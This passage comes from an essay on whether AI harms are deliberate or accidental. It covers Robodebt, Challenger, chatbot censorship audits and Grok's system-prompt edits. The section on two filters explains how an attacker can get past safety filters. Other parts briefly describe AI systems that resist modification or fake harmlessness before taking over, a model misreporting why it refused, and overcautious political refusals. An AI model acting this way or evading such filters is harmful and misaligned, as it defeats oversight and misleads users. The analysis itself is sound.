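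In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled several times that averages couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, and it went on using averages until November 2019. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and heard from families whose relatives had killed themselves after receiving demands for money.

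People in the same government were responsible for Robodebt in different ways. A cabinet minister who believed the proposal was responsible for an application failure. An official who knew that averaging produced false debts and kept quiet was responsible for deliberate design, because the savings depended on the averaging that made the scheme unfit. Critch and Russell's objection to assuming a single intention applies within one organisation as well as between several.

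### Degrees of intent

Gipiškis and colleagues allow for risks that are "partially intentional" and note that intent is sometimes difficult to establish. A person can want the harm itself or want something that requires it. Short of that, she can want only the AI's behaviour but expect it to cause harm, suspect a problem and avoid looking into it, or fail to notice what a careful person would have noticed. Lawyers use terms such as recklessness and negligence for some of these cases. In everyday speech, someone might call any of the last three an accident.

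A person's place on this scale can also change without her doing anything new. If the executive's chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, the harm may be an accident for the first month, but if she leaves the chatbot running after reading the complaints, she is choosing to let it continue.

How quickly people stop causing harm once they know about it is some evidence of how much they mind. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering model after three days. X announced a general block about three weeks after launching its editing feature, and Reuters journalists could still get some sexualised images in February. The Australian government continued Robodebt for more than two years after the tribunal's first rulings. But the cost of stopping varied widely. OpenAI could return to its previous model almost for free, while Australian ministers had already counted the savings from Robodebt in their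 budget. We can't tell from OpenAI's speed alone whether it would have acted as quickly if it had had no earlier model to return to.

The budget also shows that a deliberate harmful choice requires little malice. Governments try to save money every year, mostly without hurting anyone. An investigator who searched the Robodebt files for hatred of the poor might have found nothing worth reporting, even though the files contained the legal advice all along.

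## Is deliberate harm harder to prevent than accidental harm?

Working out what people intended matters more if deliberate harm is also the hardest kind to stop. Yampolskiy ranks AI made malevolent on purpose as both the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He repeated this view in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016).

### Yampolskiy's argument

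His conclusion seems to rest on three premises:

1. A person who builds a harmful AI on purpose can include any fault that a well-meaning developer might introduce by mistake.
2. That person will aim for the worst possible outcome.
3. That person will resist attempts to correct the AI.

Yampolskiy states the premise about faults and seems to take the other two for granted. His argument does answer critics who say that the dangers of AI are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. He points out that even if those side effects never appear, someone could design an AI to be dangerous.

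The premise about faults compares only the worst cases. It does not cover how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it usually is. Similarly, a poisoner can put anything into a soup that a careless cook can, so the worst poisoned soup is at least as bad as the worst kitchen accident, but careless cooks make far more people ill.

A saboteur can only introduce faults that somebody understands. Grey and Segerie give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers put into refrigerators and fire extinguishers and which damaged the ozone layer. Someone who wanted to destroy the ozone layer in 1930 would not have known how, because chemists only worked out the mechanism in 1974. If an AI with a badly chosen goal killed everyone, an AI built out of hatred could hardly do worse, except by making people suffer first.

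Few people who use AI to cause harm want the worst possible outcome. An extortionist, for example, needs victims who can still pay. But even an attacker with a limited aim can choose when to act. He can attack a hospital's computers during an epidemic, whereas an accidental failure would happen then only by chance.

The more of a system someone controls, the better they can resist correction. A developer who wants the harm can refuse to switch the system off. A criminal who uses a company's model loses access if the company bans him, though he may be able to get the same abilities elsewhere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to misuse assumes dangerous abilities will come from advanced models made by centralised developers. If those abilities instead came from combining several easily reproduced parts, a criminal could rebuild a protected part without its safeguards.

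### Random faults and intelligent opponents

The best reason to fear deliberate harm is that an opponent, unlike most faults, reacts to safeguards. The computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham explained the difference in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) using two imaginary computers. Murphy's computer, named after the law that anything that can go wrong will, makes random errors. An enemy controls Satan's computer and makes it give subtly wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

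One example is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work at night, when its main computers were busy, so it stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip. The machine decrypted the PIN and compared it with the one the customer typed, but nothing connected the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money.

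Random damage to the strip would rarely have exposed this flaw, because it would have had to produce another customer's account number and leave the PIN intact. The criminal made exactly that change every time, and taught others to do the same. The bank eventually had to make its machines check every withdrawal with the main computers.

Experts also miss such flaws. In 1978, Needham helped design a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity by exchanging a few messages. No one noticed for 17 years that a third party could sit between the computers and impersonate one to the other. Anderson and Needham compare this to an amateur who plays two grandmasters by post, one as white and one as black, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other. The amateur will either beat one of them or draw with both.

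An opponent can also repeat a successful attack. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes an adversary who tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again".

### Getting past two checks

Suppose a company runs everything its chatbot writes through two filters, each of which misses one harmful answer in 100. If the filters are independent, a harmful answer that the chatbot gives by mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both.

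| Source of the harmful answer | Chance of passing the first filter | Chance of passing the second filter | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random mistake | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Someone who knows a gap in the first filter | Certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Someone who knows a gap in each filter | Certain | Certain | Certain |

An attacker who doesn't know the gaps may still find them. If he can see only whether an answer got through, he will need about 10,000 attempts on average. If he can also see which filter stopped him, he will need only about 200, because he can find a way past the first filter in about 100 attempts and keep using it while he spends about 100 more on the second. This is a good reason not to tell users which filter blocked them.

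But failed attempts can also give him away, and the company can then ban him, which it can't do with random mistakes. If each failed attempt carried a 5% chance of a permanent ban, he would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of making 200 of them without being banned. He could open new accounts, so the company's safety would depend partly on how well it recognised him.

If there are enough mistakes, they can also get past filters as often as deliberate attacks do, even though they aren't designed to. If ordinary use produced a million harmful answers a year, about 100 would get past both filters. An attacker who knew the gaps in both would have to attack 100 times to get as many through.

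The filters may not be independent, either. If both were trained on the same examples, they will tend to miss the same answers. In the extreme case, the second filter would catch nothing that the first had missed, and one mistake in 100 would get through.

Faults and opponents also differ less when an AI system can plan, because the fault itself may react to safeguards. Yampolskiy describes systems that nobody made malevolent but that protect themselves from modification, or pretend to be harmless for years while waiting to take over. Such an accident could be at least as hard to stop as a hostile person, and the threat of prison would not deter the system. This seems to be the most serious problem with ranking deliberate malevolence above everything else.

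Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also suggest that a safety mechanism isn't functional unless it can resist malevolent people, which is too strong. A smoke alarm won't stop an arsonist who removes its battery, but smoke alarms still save lives. They add that every security system eventually fails. That may be true, but it matters a great deal whether failure takes a week or 17 years.

Preventing accidents also prevents some attacks. Anderson and Needham report that most security failures found in surveys of banks and utility meters came from people exploiting blunders by designers and managers. In one prepaid electricity system, the designers protected the amount of credit on each token but not the price per unit, so people could make tokens that set the price to a fraction of a cent and kept a meter running almost forever. Fixing the designers' honest mistake would have stopped the thieves.

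### Concealment, repair and copies

Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal shows how much depends on whether the owner of faulty software wants to fix it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while it was under way. It was selling them in the United States by 2009. When researchers found high emissions on the road in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015.

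In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines took days to repair.

The accident spread faster, but everyone could see it, and its owner wanted it to stop. Volkswagen's software went undetected for years because its designers knew how regulators would look for the problem. After researchers found the high emissions, the company used its knowledge of the cars to delay an explanation. Yet Volkswagen probably wanted to sell diesel cars without paying for better exhaust systems, not to pollute the air.

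An accidental or deliberate flaw in an AI model can reach everyone who uses the model. An accidental flaw will often show up in a few copies first, which gives the developer some warning. Someone who plants a flaw could make every copy behave well until the same moment, for example in a plot that relied on the model's secret loyalty.

When an outsider causes the harm, the owner usually wants to stop it. The British bank and its customers both wanted to stop it, even though the bank had to rebuild its system. Yampolskiy's argument therefore applies better to harmful developers and deployers than to people who misuse a system that someone else controls.

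### What incident counts can show

Accidents probably happen far more often than deliberate attacks. Any deployed system can fail, while an attack needs someone who wants to carry it out and is able to. Incident databases offer some support for this, but they vary enormously in how many incidents they count as intentional.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near misses involving AI. Human reviewers labelled 100 of its incidents for an early classification, *CSETv0*. A language model later labelled 988 incidents.

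| Labels | Accidental | Deliberate | Unclear or other | Meaning of "deliberate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 72 | 4 | 24 | The system behaved roughly as someone responsible for it expected |
| Language model | 560 | 416 | 12 | The harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal |

The share of deliberate incidents is 4% in one set and 42% in the other. Part of the gap may reflect a real increase, since the automatically labeled set covers more recent incidents. A chart from the MIT AI Risk Repository, based on similar labels, shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud. But the repository warns that people submit reports voluntarily and that the language model assigning the labels makes mistakes.

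Different definitions probably explain some of the gap too. The automatic labels list humans as the main cause of only 281 incidents and "other" as the main cause of eight, so at least 127 of the 416 "intentional" incidents must be labelled as caused mainly by an AI system.

The database is also a poor source of evidence about intent. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) say that the database records allegations without deciding whether each claim is true. They tell editors to leave speculative motives out of descriptions, and usually their own interpretation of intent as well. This makes the descriptions fairer, but anyone who later labels intent has to rely on news reports and other documents that may contain only speculation about it.

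The database's list of deployers doesn't help much because it can include attackers as well as the companies they attack. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems and are listed as deployers alongside Meta.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's monitor lists events that could have led to harm separately, as hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks whether a repeated failure should count once or many times. The answer could change the recorded ratio of accidents to attacks even if the events themselves were the same.

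Many accidents never reach these databases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the American financial regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, but if a hospital's software ranks patients badly, only the hospital may know. Deliberate harm would also go uncounted if it were successfully concealed.

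Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, examined a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and linked 89 to errors, malfunctions or bias. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had built a system to cause harm or misused an existing one. She classified most incidents as unintentional, but she counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. She also thinks the database overrepresents dramatic misuse because it depends on journalists. These two biases affect the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

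Hoffmann reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Yampolskiy. She argues that unintentional harm is more complicated to reduce than deliberate harm, because there is no attacker to identify and stop, and many people may have to change what they do. They disagree partly because Yampolskiy asks which single system would be hardest to defend against, while Hoffmann asks how to reduce the harm that AI causes overall. Identifying an attacker helps only if someone can reach him, and a state hacker may be safe in his own country. But the threat of punishment deters some attackers, whereas it can reduce software faults only by making the software's owners more careful.

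Responsibility may be hardest to assign when no one intended the harm. If competition makes every developer less cautious, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns it may, replacing one developer with someone kinder might change little.

Companies also have less incentive to prevent harms that affect everyone a little. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. They suggest that no single victim can hold a company to account for such harms. Some of these harms are deliberate, such as disinformation campaigns, but companies would have the same weak incentive to prevent unintended ones.

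### The Challenger launch

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that mechanisms with different causes can also combine. In the well-documented loss of the space shuttle Challenger, pressure from a customer helped turn a known fault into a disaster. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol had built for its customer, NASA.

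The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the evening before the launch. The forecast was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stop the joint's rubber O-rings from sealing in time. On a conference call, the company's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the company's advice.

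Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, a senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

Lund later explained that his company had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. The engineers had evidence of danger but no proof that the motor would fail, so they lost the argument once the burden of proof was reversed.

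The joint's two O-rings were not independent checks, because the same cold affected both. Some managers took comfort in the second as a backup, although NASA had classed the joint since 1982 as a part without one. NASA's four levels of review before a launch weren't independent either, because each depended on what the level below reported. A manager had waived a launch restriction imposed because of the O-rings six times in a row, and the most senior officials didn't know the restriction existed.

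The decision to launch was deliberate, but nobody on the call wanted the joint to fail. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer", which is a commercial motive. Jerry Mason, the manager who had spoken of hats, testified that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that others suspected Thiokol's managers were worried about a bid for a new contract. It adds that nobody ever proved a rumour of political pressure to launch before the president's State of the Union address that day.

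Pressure to meet a faster flight schedule had been building for years. The Rogers Commission criticised this "unrelenting pressure" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). According to the commission, managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, says the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time a damaged O-ring came back from a successful flight, they had become more used to the damage, until it seemed normal. If she is right, replacing ruthless managers with conscientious ones would not have been enough, because these managers already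 thought they were being careful.

The Challenger disaster was probably easier to prevent than most deliberate harm, because the people with the power to stop the launch wanted the crew to survive and only needed to hear the warning. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety engineer to the conference call in which Thiokol initially advised against launching. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the officials in charge about that advice. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have waited for warmer weather if he had known.

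## Telling design from accident: how chatbots answer political questions

Researchers who study a chatbot usually have only its answers, whereas the Rogers Commission could question everyone who had been on the conference call. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes asking four language models in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989. One produced party propaganda, one gave the facts, one made things up and one evaded the question. Somebody may have designed the three bad answers, since China's government has suppressed discussion of the killings ever since, but the answers alone don't show whether anyone did.

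A chatbot can slant or withhold a political answer for several reasons. The law may require it, or the chatbot's owner may want it. The text the model learned from may be one-sided. Training meant to stop the model from helping criminals may have made it overly cautious about politics too. The model may also lack the information.

These causes enter at different stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, the developer adjusts how the model answers, using example answers and people's ratings. The developer can then add filters and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Somebody has to write an instruction or a filter, so these are nearly always deliberate, but pretraining can slant a model without anyone noticing.

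### Censorship required by law

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms "the nation's image". Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and must register before release, as platforms' recommendation algorithms already had to. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. The internet regulator says 238 services registered in 2024.

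Officials also check the models' answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), cite a Carnegie Endowment report that the regulator's audits focused strongly on answers to politically sensitive questions. They also quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content. There is little doubt, then, about what the government wants, but it is harder to show that a particular chatbot behaves as it does because its developer complied.

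Pan and Xu asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

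The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some of those were false. One called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan, which refused to answer most often, was completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time.

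Pan and Xu tested several innocent explanations. One is that decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it might be ignorant without anyone at the company intending that. If this were the full explanation, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This test is weaker than it looks, because what a model learns from Chinese text can affect its English answers.

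Chinese developers might also have had less computing power, or customers who wanted different things. Either should affect harmless questions as well as sensitive ones. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people can look up on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank, so general incompetence is an unlikely explanation. The result is less useful for telling a company's filters from gaps in its training text, because censors have been removing text on the same sensitive subjects for years.

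The third clue is timing. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, and it refused least often. This evidence is weaker than that of Beraja and colleagues, who could compare police purchases of facial recognition before and after many separate protests, while Pan and Xu had one model from before the rules and three from after. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness, and Chinese internet companies were censoring their users long before 2023.

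Asking each question 100 times shows precisely how each model responds, but the study still covers only four companies, which is a small sample. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Their count of refusals also includes replies such as "I don't know", some of which may have been true.

Frank's experiments test more directly whether the models lack the information. He found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguished politically sensitive questions from similar harmless ones, and subtracted it while the model was writing its answer. He did this to four models, three of them Chinese. Three of the four then answered accurately, so at least two of the Chinese models already had the information, and something in their training had led them not to use it. The fourth often substituted the wrong historical events.

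Frank also compared this pattern with the one for dangerous requests, such as help with hacking. In models from three of the four developers he examined, the two patterns were almost unrelated. If a developer had just made its model too cautious about everything, we would expect more overlap. But Frank found that models also separate food from technology well, so a separate pattern for politics doesn't prove that anyone taught the model to treat politics separately.

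DeepSeek's own service provides simpler evidence. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, an early 2025 audit that used a list of 646 sensitive topics, reports that the service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A model that had never read about a subject would not produce that message. Somebody built a filter, so this is deliberate design, whether DeepSeek agreed with the government or only wanted to stay in business.

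Developers under the same law can behave very differently. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts designed to reveal censorship, whereas DeepSeek's R1 showed a strong pattern of censorship. Alibaba may have left the filtering to whoever deployed the model.

A low refusal rate can also be misleading. Frank found that the refusal rate in one family of models fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers came to follow the Chinese government's account more closely. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change in models that interpret images. A fluent one-sided answer doesn't alert users that something is missing, as a refusal would, so they have less reason to look elsewhere. A test that only counts refusals would record this change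 as an improvement.

### What models learn from state media

A government can also influence a model without ever contacting its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six connected studies of how this happens.

The researchers began with text that the Chinese state had written or selected: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of them and 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from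 a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have used most of the matching documents.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so for the second study the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Their training text probably included the state media phrases.

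The third study is the best evidence of cause. The researchers took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese text: news that followed government scripts, other state-controlled news about the same subjects from the same dates, and ordinary web pages. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

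When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After the researchers retrained it on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy, though they had not instructed it to praise anyone. But they used a much higher concentration of propaganda than a commercial developer would, and they acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time, as they would by chance. In the fifth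 study, the researchers found the same pattern when they asked several commercial models questions that real people had posted online.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, so much of the text in that language probably comes from there. Where the press was less free, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be more favourable to the country's institutions and leaders in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people in such countries may write more respectfully about their leaders for other reasons. The researchers also used AI models to judge which answer was more favourable. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did, although in the Chinese case, Waight and colleagues' human judges found a difference in the same direction.

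Most of these audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues later repeated three of the studies on newer models for a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom correlated very strongly with more favourable answers in the local language (r = −0.89). The newer models also completed the state's phrases far more often than the older ones did.

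One of the newer models, from DeepSeek, was the most favourable to China in both languages. This is a clue to whether the slant was deliberate, because a slant picked up from training text should be strongest in the language of that text, while a developer who wanted a slant would probably want it in every language.

Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". The Chinese government intended to influence readers, but it wrote most of this material before chatbots mattered, and OpenAI had no apparent wish to repeat it. Now that the effect is public, a government could publish large numbers of articles online meant for language models. The government would then be slanting the answers deliberately, while the developer would still be doing so by accident, and a user would see the same answer as before.

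### Models that resemble their makers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than asking chatbots directly for their political opinions, which produces inconsistent answers.

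American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty.

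Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes, though their paper's title makes the result sound like a finding about what developers want. Developers in the same country tend to use similar text, hire similar people to rate answers, sell to similar customers and obey the same laws. If laboratories in Paris and Riyadh each asked local people to choose the most helpful and respectful answer, their models would probably disagree about religion and the monarchy, even if neither laboratory had any political aim.

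One model in the study, Teuken, was designed to reflect European values, and it stood out in that direction. We know this was the intention because its developers announced it. We could have inferred very little from the model's position on a chart. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's was. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have wanted to do well in international rankings, which would mean the political difference had a commercial motive.

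Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find the stage of training at which national preferences appear. They tested seven models before and after post-training, using 79 short scenarios. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and is destroyed, and the model has to say which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles, and ignored answers that were inconsistent when they asked the question the other way round.

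Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with their developer's home country. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland.

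The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly against China. With only seven models, the pattern could also be due to chance. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight.

These results may be compatible with the finding that training text matters, though the two seem to conflict. A model may pick up a preference in pretraining that a multiple-choice test can't reveal until post-training has taught the model to answer questions. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out. Waight and colleagues mostly compared the same model in different languages, so both teams could be right.

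Even for Qwen, knowing which stage of training produced the result doesn't show whether anyone at Alibaba wanted it. Bladon and Bent point out that post-training for another purpose, such as making a model helpful or harmless, could also change how favourable it is to different countries. The Western models support this caution, since Meta's and Google's became less favourable to China even though no known law requires it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines the internal workings of Qwen2.5 and finds that post-training changed how the model processed China-sensitive subjects in a way that ordinary examples couldn't account for. This was not true of Llama 2. The paper does not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

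Alibaba could settle the matter by publishing its post-training examples. If they include thousands of sample answers about Taiwan in the government's preferred wording, somebody designed the slant. If they are mostly about cooking and computer code, the slant was probably an accident.

### Refusals that nobody has explained

Some refusals are hard to explain because they can't be traced to an obvious law or owner. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports on tests of ten models from six companies, five of them American. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by money Meta placed in a trust. Meta made one of the models but had no role in the research.

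In March 2026, the Board's researchers made the same requests about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

| Request | Refusals for permissive places | Refusals for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
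| A yes-or-no opinion about the authorities | 41% | 41% |
| A justification of violence, or satire depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and granted all five for one criticising Donald Trump. Its stated reason for refusing to criticise Turkey's president was that it couldn't target any world leader, "regardless of country". That was untrue, since it wrote the flyers criticising Trump. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is also generated text, and the Board warns against treating it as an explanation.

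The Board could not determine the cause. It thinks that some of the weaker differences may come from training text and that the more consistent ones probably come from post-training. The results offer some further clues.

The models may have been trying to protect the user. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but the models probably received only the text and could reasonably have assumed the user was in Bangkok, where insulting the king can lead to years in prison. Most models refused flyers more often than poems. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

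But personal danger doesn't explain the results for Taiwan. People there can criticise their government freely, yet Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. The models may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive, or a developer may have wanted to avoid offending China.

It seems less likely that developers set out to please repressive governments in general. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. A developer trying to please the Saudi government, for example, would be unlikely to want that result.

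The Board could test the safety explanation by adding a sentence to each request, such as "I live in Brisbane and the protest is here." If the refusals mostly disappeared, they were probably precautions for the user's safety. If they continued, the Board would have more reason to suspect a rule about particular leaders.

The refusals are avoidable, since Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem the Board asked for. Developers that leave the refusals in place after the Board's report do so knowingly, as do those that leave the wrong answers about voting uncorrected.

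### Grok's instructions

Grok is unusual because outsiders have been able to read some of its instructions. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for making the change without approval.

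In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. VentureBeat quotes xAI's explanation that someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said the change violated its policies, and promised to start publishing Grok's system prompts and to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

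Whoever typed these instructions wanted what they asked for, so both edits were deliberate, but it is less clear whether the company wanted them. The first edit protected Musk's reputation, and the second matched public claims by Musk, who grew up in South Africa. This gives reason to suspect he approved, but an employee hoping to please him might have made them unasked. At the very least, xAI's controls were poor, because three months after the first incident one person could still rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users.

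The July edits were different because xAI published them itself. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. PolitiFact reports that xAI instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The full instruction added that such claims should be well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, apologised, and blamed an update to other code that had led Grok to imitate users' extremist posts.

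The published instructions prove that xAI wanted Grok to distrust the media and worry less about giving offence, but not that anyone there wanted it to praise Hitler, which was neither well substantiated nor good for business. The antisemitic posts were probably an accidental result of a deliberate choice, like the flattery in OpenAI's update. The instructions may not have been the whole cause, because xAI could also have changed Grok's training or given it other instructions that it didn't publish.

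Later that month, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, often searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. It didn't do this when someone asked about the best kind of mango. The Decoder checked the published prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

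The published prompt makes it less likely that Musk ordered Grok to agree with him, though the searches alone could reasonably have suggested that he did. The prompt can't show whether Grok's training had rewarded agreement. The correction is some evidence that xAI didn't want the behaviour, at least once people had noticed it.

### "Woke AI" and the dispute over neutrality

President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on July 23, 2025, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order covers only what the government buys, so it is much narrower than China's Measures. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change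 its model for everybody than to maintain two versions.

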